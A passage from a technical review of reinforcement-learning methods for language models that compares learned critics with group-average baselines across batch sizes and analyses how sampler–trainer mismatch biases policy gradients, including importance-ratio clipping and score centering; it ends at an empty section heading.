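Even a critic that will eventually be useful can do harm early in training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use explained variance to decide when to trust it. Let $P_V$ be the variance of the true value across states, $P_\delta$ the variance of the critic's error, and $N$ the remaining variance of the return due to later sampling. If the critic's error is unrelated to that later sampling, then

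$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{N + P_\delta}{N + P_V} = \frac{P_V - P_\delta}{P_V + N}.$$

Explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's error varies less than the true value does. Subtracting the critic's prediction then gives a less variable advantage than subtracting the average return. For example, if $P_V$ is 0.04, $P_\delta$ is 0.09 and $N$ is 0.2, the explained variance is −0.21, so the average return is the better baseline.

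EVPO calculates this separately for each prompt's group of responses. It uses the critic when the result is positive and the group mean otherwise. This avoids the problem with VinePPO's critics, since identifying a hard prompt doesn't help to explain differences between the responses to it.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a bad critic causes worse training. They added random noise to a trained critic while the policy learned a grid-world game, and performance fell as the noise increased. In the main experiments, EVPO had the highest success rate on all four tasks:

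| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

Each test used only 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the small differences in mathematics are uncertain. The guarantee that EVPO never has more variance than either alternative is also weaker in practice, because EVPO must estimate explained variance from a small group. Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so a critic that always predicts 5 too much has the same explained variance as one without this error. But the error makes every multiplier 5 too low and greatly increases the noise in the gradient.

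Venkatraman and colleagues propose a gradual alternative called TETHER. Its baseline is

$$b = (1-\rho)\, b_{\mathrm{RLOO}} + \rho\, \hat V(s_t),$$

where $b_{\mathrm{RLOO}}$ is the mean reward of the other responses. They choose $\rho$ to make the baseline predict the observed rewards as accurately as possible. A poor critic leads to a $\rho$ near 0, and a good one to a $\rho$ near 1. TETHER improved on the ordinary critic across several reasoning tasks and matched or outperformed the group mean.

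### Critics for agents that use tools

Groups are especially inconvenient for agents that run programs or edit code, because some attempts take much longer than others and training on a group can't start until the slowest one finishes. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) train on each response as soon as it is finished, using a critic instead of the group mean. Their method, SAO, was used in training the open model GLM-5.2.

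Text from a tool complicates GAE because the policy didn't choose it. SAO leaves out the critic's predictions within this text. The residual for the last token of an action compares the predicted value at that token with the value at the start of the model's next action. If a program's output reveals an error and the predicted value drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the last token before the output has a residual of −0.6. This removes the noise from predictions in the middle of the output. Hou and colleagues say it filters out the randomness of the tool's feedback, but the next prediction still depends on what the tool returned.

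SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update so that it can keep up with the changing policy. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, which had produced very large gradients. The next table gives accuracy on two sets of competition problems, with a Python tool available:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
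| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| GRPO with SAO's off-policy correction | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

The second critic update helped on both tests, but freezing the attention layers made a clear difference only on the AIME. The large gap in the last row shows that a method that samples one response per prompt depends heavily on a good baseline.

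Hou and colleagues also found that SAO needs extensive critic pretraining, because a critic that starts with poor predictions is a major bottleneck. *Li²SAO* (2026) tries to make SAO work without that pretraining.

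## A test of critics against group averages

Most papers that report strong results with a critic compare it with GRPO at a single batch size, such as 512 for VAPO and 128 for SAO. Larger batches reduce the noise in the gradient but not the bias, so the better method at one batch size may be worse at another. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, therefore trained both kinds of method at batch sizes from 4 to 65,536, in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models.

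### One objective and three settings

Both methods maximize the same objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[M(\rho_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

where $M(\rho)$ equals the importance ratio $\rho$ if it lies between 0.5 and 5, and zero otherwise. This rule replaces the clipping in both PPO and GRPO, so the main difference left is how each method estimates the advantage. "PPO" here means a critic with GAE and one response per prompt. "GRPO" means a group average, usually over 16 responses.

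PPO uses the length-adaptive $\lambda$ and trains the critic on observed rewards. Wei and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 to rely heavily on the critic's later predictions, or to 0.5 or 1.5 to rely on them less. The critic also receives information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer.

| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
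| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Batch sizes | 4–65,536 | 4–4,096 | 128–2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks are Pendulum, in which the policy swings a pole upright, and HalfCheetah, in which it controls six joints of a simulated runner. Wei and colleagues gave the whole reward at the last step of both tasks, as in language tasks. In the terminal tasks, the model runs shell commands on an isolated system, and hidden tests of the result determine the reward.

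### Alignment and noise scale

Common optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel out the length of the gradient, so its direction matters more. Wei and colleagues therefore describe an estimator by two numbers. Let $g$ be the true policy gradient, $\mu$ the estimator's average, and $V$ the variance of an estimate from one response. Then

$$c = \cos(\mu, g), \qquad \nu = \frac{V}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

The alignment $c$ is 1 when the estimator points in the right direction on average. The noise scale $\nu$ is the batch size at which the noise is as large as the average gradient. An error that only shortens the gradient, such as including a response's own reward in the group mean, doesn't lower $c$.

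In a batch of $B$ responses, the variance falls to $V/B$. The batch gradient then has an average component of $c\,\|\mu\|$ along $g$ and a root-mean-square length of $\|\mu\|\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$. Dividing one by the other gives the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

which is accurate when the length of the gradient varies little from batch to batch. A larger batch brings the cosine closer to $c$ but never above it.

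Write $c_P$ and $\nu_P$ for PPO's values, and $c_G$ and $\nu_G$ for GRPO's. Setting the expressions for the two methods equal, squaring and solving for $B$ gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2}.$$

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400. The crossover is at (0.64 × 400 − 1 × 100) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 433 responses. The last column below shows a critic that the policy relies on less, with an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 200.

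| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 256 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 1,024 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

GRPO overtakes the lightly used critic only at about 1,650 responses, and at 4,096 the gap is still so small that it might not be noticeable in training. The formula gives a positive crossover only if PPO has lower alignment but enough less noise that its $c^2/\nu$ is higher. If a critic lowers the alignment without reducing the noise, GRPO is better at every batch size.

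### The effect of length

The linear bound on the variance of REINFORCE also limits its noise scale. For a response of $H$ tokens,

$$\nu \le \frac{CH}{\|g\|^2} - 1.$$

As before, $C$ limits the expected squared score of each token, and the total reward must lie between 0 and 1 at every length. The noise scale grows at most linearly with length only if the true gradient also stays above a fixed size as responses get longer. The bound applies to plain REINFORCE, and Wei and colleagues don't extend it to group baselines or bootstrapped advantages.

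If both noise scales doubled and the alignments stayed the same, the crossover batch size would double too. A critic could therefore be better over a wider range of batch sizes on a longer task, but an upper bound isn't enough to show that it would be.

In RLHF with a KL penalty, the assumption of a bounded reward is doubtful. The penalties add up over the response, so the range of the total reward can grow with length. If the total reward lies between $-M_H$ and $M_H$, the bound on the variance becomes $C M_H^2 H$. When $M_H$ is proportional to length, this bound grows with the cube of the length.

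### Results in control

Wei and colleagues count a method as leading if its average score is higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference, and otherwise call the result a tie. The table shows the batch size at and above which GRPO led or tied, or lists PPO if PPO still led at the largest batch.

| Task | Actions | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | led from 4 | led from 4 | led from 4 |
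| Pendulum | 25 | led from 256 | led from 1,024 | led from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | led from 65,536 | tied from 65,536 | tied from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | led from 16 | led from 16 | led from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | led from 4,096 | tied from 16,384 | PPO |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | tied from 256 | PPO | PPO |

Longer episodes generally helped PPO, and so did relying less on the critic's later predictions. The main exception is HalfCheetah with 200 actions and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, where GRPO matched PPO at only 256 episodes. Heavy bootstrapping may have reduced PPO's accuracy so much there that the critic's lower noise no longer helped.

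Setting $\lambda$ to 1, which removes bootstrapping, gave scores within 0.004 of those with $\alpha$ at 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic therefore helped in these tasks mostly by providing a baseline for each state.

These results use GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Adding the division made little difference except in Pendulum with 25 actions, where it lowered the score. Rewards in control tasks are continuous, so some groups had almost no spread, and dividing gave them as much weight as groups that were much more informative. Right-or-wrong rewards limit this problem, because a group of 16 with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation of at least 0.24.

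### Results with language models

The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and the average score on two sets of terminal tasks.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
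| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 responses per update and by 1.9 points with 16. At 1,024 responses, GRPO was level with the two lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO and 2 points ahead of the heavily bootstrapped one. Batch size mattered more than the method, since GRPO gained 8 points between batches of 4 and 1,024. But every run had the same number of updates, so runs with larger batches also trained on far more responses.

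The critic made a larger difference in the terminal tasks, where PPO led by up to 4.7 points at a batch size of 128 and 5.9 points at 512. At 2,048, all three methods were within 0.6 points. Each figure comes from only one training run. Wei and colleagues repeated the final test eight times, which measures the noise in the test but not the variation between training runs. The two versions of PPO swapped places between 128 and 512, but this could easily be chance.

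A more accurate critic did not necessarily produce a better policy. In mathematics, a critic that was given the reference answer and solution explained 97% of the variance in reward at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic without them. The policies trained with the two critics scored within 0.3 points of each other on the five tests.

Both models are small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and automatic checks supplied all the rewards. The experiments therefore don't show where the crossover would be for a large model or with a reward model trained on human preferences. Ordinary chat responses are also much shorter than those in the terminal tasks, which might favor group averages.

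### The cost of training

A critic adds computation to every update, so it reduces total compute only if it saves enough samples. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and batches of 128 scored 33.8% in an estimated 91 GPU-hours on an Nvidia H100. GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9%. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO and used 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with batches of 1,024 had the highest average of all the runs and used less compute than any run with a larger batch.

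The estimates leave out pretraining the critic, because all the PPO runs in a setting shared one pretrained critic. Pretraining took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal tasks. A developer training just one model would have to add this, bringing PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342. The estimates also exclude idle time and the processors that run the terminal environments. Since larger batches need more of these environments, counting the processors would probably favor PPO at small batch sizes.

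### Measuring the gradients

To test the explanation, Wei and colleagues measured alignment and noise during training in the control tasks. They estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes, then calculated $c$ and $\nu$ for each method from batches of 65,536. The cosine formula predicted the results at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

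In HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO at every checkpoint after the start of training. It had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons, so the trade-off between alignment and noise held for most of training. In the other 24 comparisons, the formula favors GRPO at every batch size.

| GRPO's noise scale | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| HalfCheetah | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |

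The noise scale increased with episode length in both tasks, but not linearly. Making episodes five times as long raised it 14-fold in HalfCheetah and 34-fold in Pendulum. A further eightfold increase only doubled it in HalfCheetah and hardly changed it in Pendulum. The linear bound predicts the actual growth poorly, partly because the size of the true gradient also changes with length.

The measurements don't cover the language models' training, which uses AdamW and samples from slightly older policies. They also compare gradients for a fixed policy, whereas PPO and GRPO can lead to different policies after many updates. The language model results follow the pattern the theory predicts, but other differences between the methods could produce a similar pattern.

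### Learning rates and batch size

Wei and colleagues kept the policy's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ for all batch sizes in the language model experiments. A larger batch gives a more reliable gradient, so it can usually support larger steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested a rule for the Adam optimizer that raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size:

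$$\eta(B) = \eta_0\sqrt{B/B_0}.$$

They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, using the same number of GPUs each time, and recorded how long it took to reach about 77% accuracy.

| Responses per update | Learning rate (millionths) | Responses needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.7 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 1.4 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
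| 2,048 | 1 (not adjusted) | 204,800 | 16.9 |
| 8,192 | 2.8 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 4 | 196,610 | 14.7 |

With the adjusted rate, the model learned about the same amount from each response at batch sizes from 512 to 8,192. Larger batches finished sooner because a GPU generates text more efficiently when it works on many responses at once. Training with 8,192 responses per update took 29% less time than with 1,024. Above 8,192, the model needed more responses in total. The exact limit is uncertain because the team tested accuracy only at intervals, and the run with 16,384 responses per update had already reached 79.6% at the checkpoint used here.

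A fixed learning rate can distort comparisons between batch sizes. In the same study, training with 2,048 responses per update took 77% longer when the learning rate was not adjusted for batch size. If the same adjustment rule and reference point applied to the smaller models in Wei and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate would be about one-sixteenth of theirs at a batch size of 4 and twice theirs at 4,096.

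At each batch size, PPO and GRPO still used the same learning rate and the same number of responses, so the comparison between them remains useful. But steps that are too large probably hurt the noisier method more. Some of GRPO's disadvantage with small batches could therefore come from the learning rate, and tuning it might move the crossover. The GPU-hour comparison is even less certain because it compares PPO at one batch size with GRPO at another.

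Li and colleagues also ran PPO, with a critic, on a model from Tencent's Hunyuan series. Learning per response was similar for batch sizes from 256 to 2,048. As the batch grew, the policy's gradient became shorter, as expected when averaging removes noise, but the critic's gradient hardly changed. The critic's best batch size may therefore differ from the policy's. Because the GRPO and PPO runs used different models and problems, the study can't show which method is better.

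### Other comparisons

Experiments on standard control problems also favor critics when batches are small. In *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO and simpler baselines in five simulated environments, with ten runs per setting. PPO did clearly better in all of them except CartPole, where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse. GRPO did no better than a baseline that subtracts a moving average of recent returns.

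Several features of the experiments weaken this evidence against group averages in language models. The groups combined episodes with different starting states, so they lacked the equivalent of the shared prompt that makes a group's average informative. Episodes earned rewards at every step, but GRPO credited each action with the whole episode's reward, including rewards earned before the action. PPO used a discount factor of 0.99 and short segments of 128 steps, while GRPO used full episodes without discounting. In HalfCheetah, GRPO failed to learn without discounting but made progress with a discount factor of 0.9. Groups of 8 generally did better than larger ones, which de Oliveira and colleagues attribute to the mixing of unrelated episodes.

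In the language model tests by Pan and colleagues, the responses in a group shared a starting point, and PPO still beat GRPO in the interactive tasks, though not in mathematics. The pattern was the same for StarPO-S, which uses a critic, and DAPO, which doesn't. StarPO-S solved 45.5% of the Sokoban puzzles and DAPO solved 16.2%, but in mathematics DAPO scored 38.5% and StarPO-S 37.1%. These results fit the idea that critics help more when a task involves many decisions, although the tests were small.

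A method that learns faster at first may also end up worse. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this problem. They describe the success rate after an amount of compute $x$ with the curve

$$R(x) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (x_{\text{mid}}/x)^s},$$

where $R_0$ is the initial success rate, $R_{\max}$ is the eventual ceiling, $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $s$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Larger batches improved more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, which concern the time needed to reach a fixed accuracy well before the end of training.

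Details of the group average had little effect on the ceiling. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all gave similar results. So did using 8, 16, 24 or 32 responses per prompt with the same total batch size. Khatri and colleagues found that numerical precision and the treatment of importance ratios had larger effects. They did not test a critic, so their curves don't show whether PPO's early lead would last or whether its ceiling would differ. Wei and colleagues' runs on language models, with at most 800 updates, are too short to show this.

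### What developers use

According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1. Khatri and colleagues compare their own training recipe with four published recipes from 2025: DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, and the methods behind Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1. All four use group averages but differ in other details. For example, Magistral divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's.

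By 2026 critics were back in use for at least one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, whose training included SAO. Tencent's researchers were also studying critics in their PPO experiments, but those experiments don't show which method the company used for its released models.

Closed laboratories disclose little about their estimators. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI for a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. Neither figure shows whether the company trained a critic, compared groups of responses or did something else.

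## Training on samples from a slightly different model

Policy gradient methods multiply each token's score by a number and rely on the score averaging to zero. The score averages to zero only if the model being trained generated the tokens. In large systems, a slightly different model nearly always generates them, and even small differences between the two models can build up until training collapses.

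### Sources of the mismatch

The program that generates responses (the sampler) and the one that computes gradients (the trainer) both round their numbers, and rounding makes the order of additions matter. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Because the sampler produces one token at a time and the trainer processes a whole response at once, they can add the same numbers in different orders and compute different probabilities for the same token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may even send a token through different parts of the network.

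Developers sometimes widen the gap on purpose by quantizing only the sampler. Quantization stores a model's parameters and intermediate results with fewer bits, which speeds up generation.

Another cause is staleness, meaning the sampler is running an older version of the parameters. Some coding tasks for agents finish in minutes and others take hours or days, so a trainer that waited for every response would often be idle. If it doesn't wait, one batch can contain text from several versions of the model, and so can a single response. Repeated updates on the same batch have a similar effect, because the first update changes the trainer's parameters.

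Ordinary software choices can add to the mismatch. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out that samplers often exclude unlikely tokens before drawing one but may report the probabilities from before the exclusion. Converting a response to text and back can also split it into different tokens. Both errors disappear if the sampler reports the distribution it used and passes on token IDs instead of text.

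### How a constant reward changes the policy

Suppose that the trainer gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each, the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and every response earns a reward of 1. With the difference between the two logits as the parameter, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. The average gradient is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = 0.1.$$

The update should be 0, because a constant reward contains no information about which answer is better. Instead, it makes "Yes" more probable and moves the trainer toward the sampler.

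If the sampler never changed, this movement would stop when the trainer's probability of "Yes" also reached 0.6. But the sampler regularly receives the trainer's new parameters, and the same error then raises its probability above the trainer's again. In the example, the error multiplies the odds of "Yes" by 1.5, so the sampler's probability is 0.69 when the trainer's is 0.6, and 0.93 when the trainer's is 0.9. The gradient shrinks but stays positive, so the trainer eventually outputs "Yes" almost every time.

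Marek and Ryabinin use this feedback loop to explain why supervised fine-tuning works on text from a completely different model, while reinforcement learning can collapse because of small numerical errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, after making small random changes to the sampler's parameters. When the sampler stayed fixed throughout training, only rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable results. When the sampler received the trainer's parameters after every step, those rewards were the least stable, and rewards centered on the group mean were the most stable.

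### Importance ratios for responses and tokens

Importance ratios correct for the mismatch. In the constant-reward example, they are 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 for "Yes" and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for "No". The average gradient becomes 0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0, as it should be.

The ratio for a complete response is the product of its token ratios, which can become very large or very small. A thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, and a thousand ratios of 0.99 multiply to about 0.00004. The estimate is still unbiased, but a few responses dominate it. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. A batch of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each is then equivalent to about 343 equally weighted responses. If each response has 10,000 tokens, the batch is equivalent to about 9.

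Using a separate ratio for each token avoids this, since a ratio of 1.01 then has the same small effect in a response of any length. However, the estimate is then unbiased for the surrogate objective from TRPO and PPO rather than for the expected reward, because the text around each token still comes from the sampler.

Han and Hu point out that the surrogate guarantees only that a small enough step improves on the sampler, the policy that generated the data. If the trainer solves 60% of problems and the sampler 55%, an update that brings the trainer to 57% satisfies the guarantee but makes the trainer worse.

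### Limiting the ratios

A token ratio can still be very large if the sampler rarely chooses the token. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.01, the ratio is 10. Most methods therefore limit the ratios. The table lists the limits Marek and Ryabinin used when comparing these methods.

| Method | Quantity limited | Range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
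| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | token ratio | up to 2 | uses the limit as the weight |
| CISPO (MiniMax, 2025) | token ratio | up to 2 | uses the limit as the weight |
| IcePop (Ling Team, 2025) | token ratio | 0.5 to 5 | drops the token |
| PPO | token ratio | 0.8 to 1.2 | drops the token if the update would move it further out |
| GSPO (Qwen, 2025) | average ratio of the response | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | applies PPO's rule to the whole response |
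| DPPO (2026) | change in the token's probability | up to 0.2 | applies PPO's rule |

TIS and CISPO are the same correction in this comparison because Marek and Ryabinin left out CISPO's other features. Both give a token with a ratio of 10 a weight of 2 in the gradient, while IcePop removes the token.

GSPO takes the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, so a thousand ratios of 1.01 give 1.01 instead of their product, about 21,000. Random differences between tokens mostly cancel in this average, so GSPO uses a very narrow clipping range. A response with an average ratio of 1.01 would be far outside it.

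PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, so a rare token's probability can change far less in absolute terms than a common one's. As Qi and colleagues explain, DPPO avoids this by dividing the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ by the probability that the sampler gave the token. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the highest allowed ratio is 1.4 for a token with a probability of 0.5, and 201 for one with a probability of 0.001, so either probability can rise by 0.2. However, DPPO still multiplies the gradient by the ratio, so the rarer token's gradient can be multiplied by up to 201.

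Limiting the ratios also brings back some of the error they were meant to correct. Take the token with a probability of 0.001 under the sampler and 0.01 under the trainer, and suppose again that every response earns 1. Using the token's logit as the parameter, the average gradient is:

| Correction | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| None | −0.0090 |
| Exact ratio | 0 |
| Ratio capped at 2 | −0.0079 |
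| Token dropped if its ratio is above 5 | −0.0099 |

The cap removes only 12% of the error, and dropping the token slightly increases it. The token rarely appears in the samples, and when it does, its weight is too small to offset the many samples that lower its probability.

### Drift and signal

Score centering, the method that Marek and Ryabinin propose, corrects the score instead of reweighting the sample. Take a fixed prefix and write $p_v$ and $q_v$ for the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities of token $v$. The score is $s_v = \nabla_\theta \log p_v$, and its average under the sampler is

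$$\bar s = \sum_v q_v\, s_v.$$

For any two quantities, the average of the product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The average update at this prefix is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,\,s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The drift depends on the rewards only through their average, so it carries no information about which tokens are good or bad. Its direction, $\bar s$, is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning on the sampler's text. On-policy, $\bar s$ is zero, so only the signal remains.

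In the "Is 7 prime?" example, the expected reward is 0.8 after "Yes" and 0 after "No", and the true gradient for the first token is 0.2. If the sampler gives "Yes" probability 0.6 and the trainer gives it 0.5, the uncorrected update averages 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. The average reward is 0.48 and $\bar s$ is 0.1, so the drift is 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.048 and the signal is the remaining 0.192. The signal differs slightly from the true gradient because the covariance uses the sampler's probabilities.

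Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces the drift without removing it. The mean estimates the expected reward for the prompt, but the expected reward is higher once a response is going well and lower once it contains a mistake. Suppose a checker gives 1 to every answer that begins with "Yes" and 0 to all others, and the sampler and trainer both give "Yes" a probability of 0.5. The group mean is about 0.5, so the expected advantage after "Yes" is about +0.5. If the sampler then gives "definitely" a probability of 0.8 and the trainer gives it 0.75, $\bar s$ is 0.05 and the drift is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. This raises the trainer's probability of "definitely" toward the sampler's, although the word has no effect on the reward. After a mistake, the expected advantage is negative, and the drift pushes the trainer away from the sampler instead.

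Marek and Ryabinin note that an exact value function would cancel the drift, because it subtracts the correct expected reward at every prefix. A critic can therefore reduce drift as well as noise. An inaccurate baseline only adds variance when training is on-policy, but it also leaves some drift in the gradient when the sampler is mismatched.

### The correction and its approximation

Score centering subtracts $\bar s$ from the score of every sampled token. The centered score $s - \bar s$ averages to zero under the sampler, which removes the drift from the average update and leaves only the signal. Unlike an importance ratio, the correction doesn't depend on which token the sampler draws, so a rare token can't make it very large. If the sampler and the trainer assign the same probabilities, $\bar s$ is zero and the update is unchanged.

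Calculating $\bar s$ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so the probabilities take up 608 kilobytes for each position in a response. A batch of 1,024 responses with 32,000 tokens each would need about 20 terabytes.

Marek and Ryabinin therefore store only the sampler's 128 most probable tokens at each position. For the remaining tokens, they use the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. Writing $H$ for the stored tokens, the approximation is

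$$\bar s \approx \sum_{v \in H} (q_v - \kappa\, p_v)\, s_v, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1 - \sum_{v \in H} q_v}{1 - \sum_{v \in H} p_v}.$$

The sum needs only the stored tokens because the trainer's average score over the whole vocabulary is zero. The other tokens therefore contribute the negative of what the stored tokens contribute, apart from the factor $\kappa$.

The 128 tokens covered more than 99.9% of the sampler's probability on average in every experiment except the one with the strongest quantization, where they covered 99.45%. Storing 32 tokens worked as well as using the full vocabulary. The correction added less than 1% to the training time with Marek and Ryabinin's own sampler, but they didn't measure the added time with the generation programs vLLM and SGLang.

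The method can also be combined with capped or masked ratios. One multiplies each score by its capped or masked ratio, then subtracts the sampler's average of these weighted scores. In the rare-token example, this would remove the remaining −0.0079.

### Experiments from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters

Marek and Ryabinin compared the corrections using REINFORCE with group-centered rewards and one update per batch. They took each correction's default limits from its original paper or from the training library verl, without further tuning.

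The first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown and added fixed random noise to the sampler's parameters at three levels. DPPO collapsed after about 160, 80 and 20 steps as the noise increased. TIS was stable at the lowest level but collapsed after about 180 and 40 steps at the other two. At the highest level, only score centering was stable, either alone or combined with TIS or IcePop's mask. The earlier collapse with more noise is consistent with drift building up over many updates.

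The next two tests used more realistic mismatches. Score centering again did best with an 8-bit sampler. When the sampler received new parameters only every 64 steps, the best results came from combining score centering with TIS or the mask. Unlike score centering alone, PPO and DAPO handled the stale sampler but collapsed with the 8-bit one.

The largest experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with three samplers. The cache mentioned in the table stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the percentages are accuracy on the training problems.

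| Sampler | No correction | IcePop's mask | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | about equal | about equal | about equal |
| 8-bit floating point, 4-bit cache | collapsed within 200 steps | collapsed late in training | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integer, 4-bit integer cache | below 5% | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

Score centering has a clear advantage only in the last row. In the middle row, it beats TIS by one point, with five runs for score centering and four for TIS. In the first row, which is closest to what a developer might use, training needed no correction for 800 steps.

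The training accuracies come from the sampler's own responses, so the decline from row to row may also reflect worse generation by the heavily quantized samplers. The responses were also short, at most 512 tokens for the small model and 1,024 for the large one. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe because they would have needed much longer runs to separate the methods under a mild one. They expect drift from a mild mismatch to cause the same problem eventually but haven't tested this.

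### When to combine centering with a group mean

Score centering subtracts a mean from the score, and group methods subtract a mean from the reward. Han and Hu work out when doing both is useful.

With a ratio for the whole response, the group mean is enough. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give leave-one-out advantages of 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Because these add up to zero, subtracting the same vector from the weighted score of every response doesn't change the gradient estimate. The average score therefore doesn't need to be calculated, which at this level would require a sum over all possible responses.

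With token ratios, the average score depends on the prefix. Different responses have different prefixes, so the amounts to subtract differ and no longer cancel. If the average scores add up to 0.3 along the correct response and 0.1 along each wrong one, the gradient estimate without centering has an error of (0.3 − 0.1)/4 = 0.05. Han and Hu therefore recommend score centering whenever a method limits its token ratios. If the ratios are exact, centering is unnecessary because the weighted scores already average to zero.

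Centering also makes the estimate unbiased with any constant baseline, even with one response per prompt. But a constant baseline gives less noise than the group mean only if it is close enough to the optimal baseline. Han and Hu expect the optimum to be above the mean reward, since longer responses have larger scores and tend to earn higher rewards. The relationship between length and reward depends on the task, though, as R1-Zero's wrong answers were longer on average than its correct ones. Han and Hu prove their results but don't test them in training.

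### Why stale samplers are different

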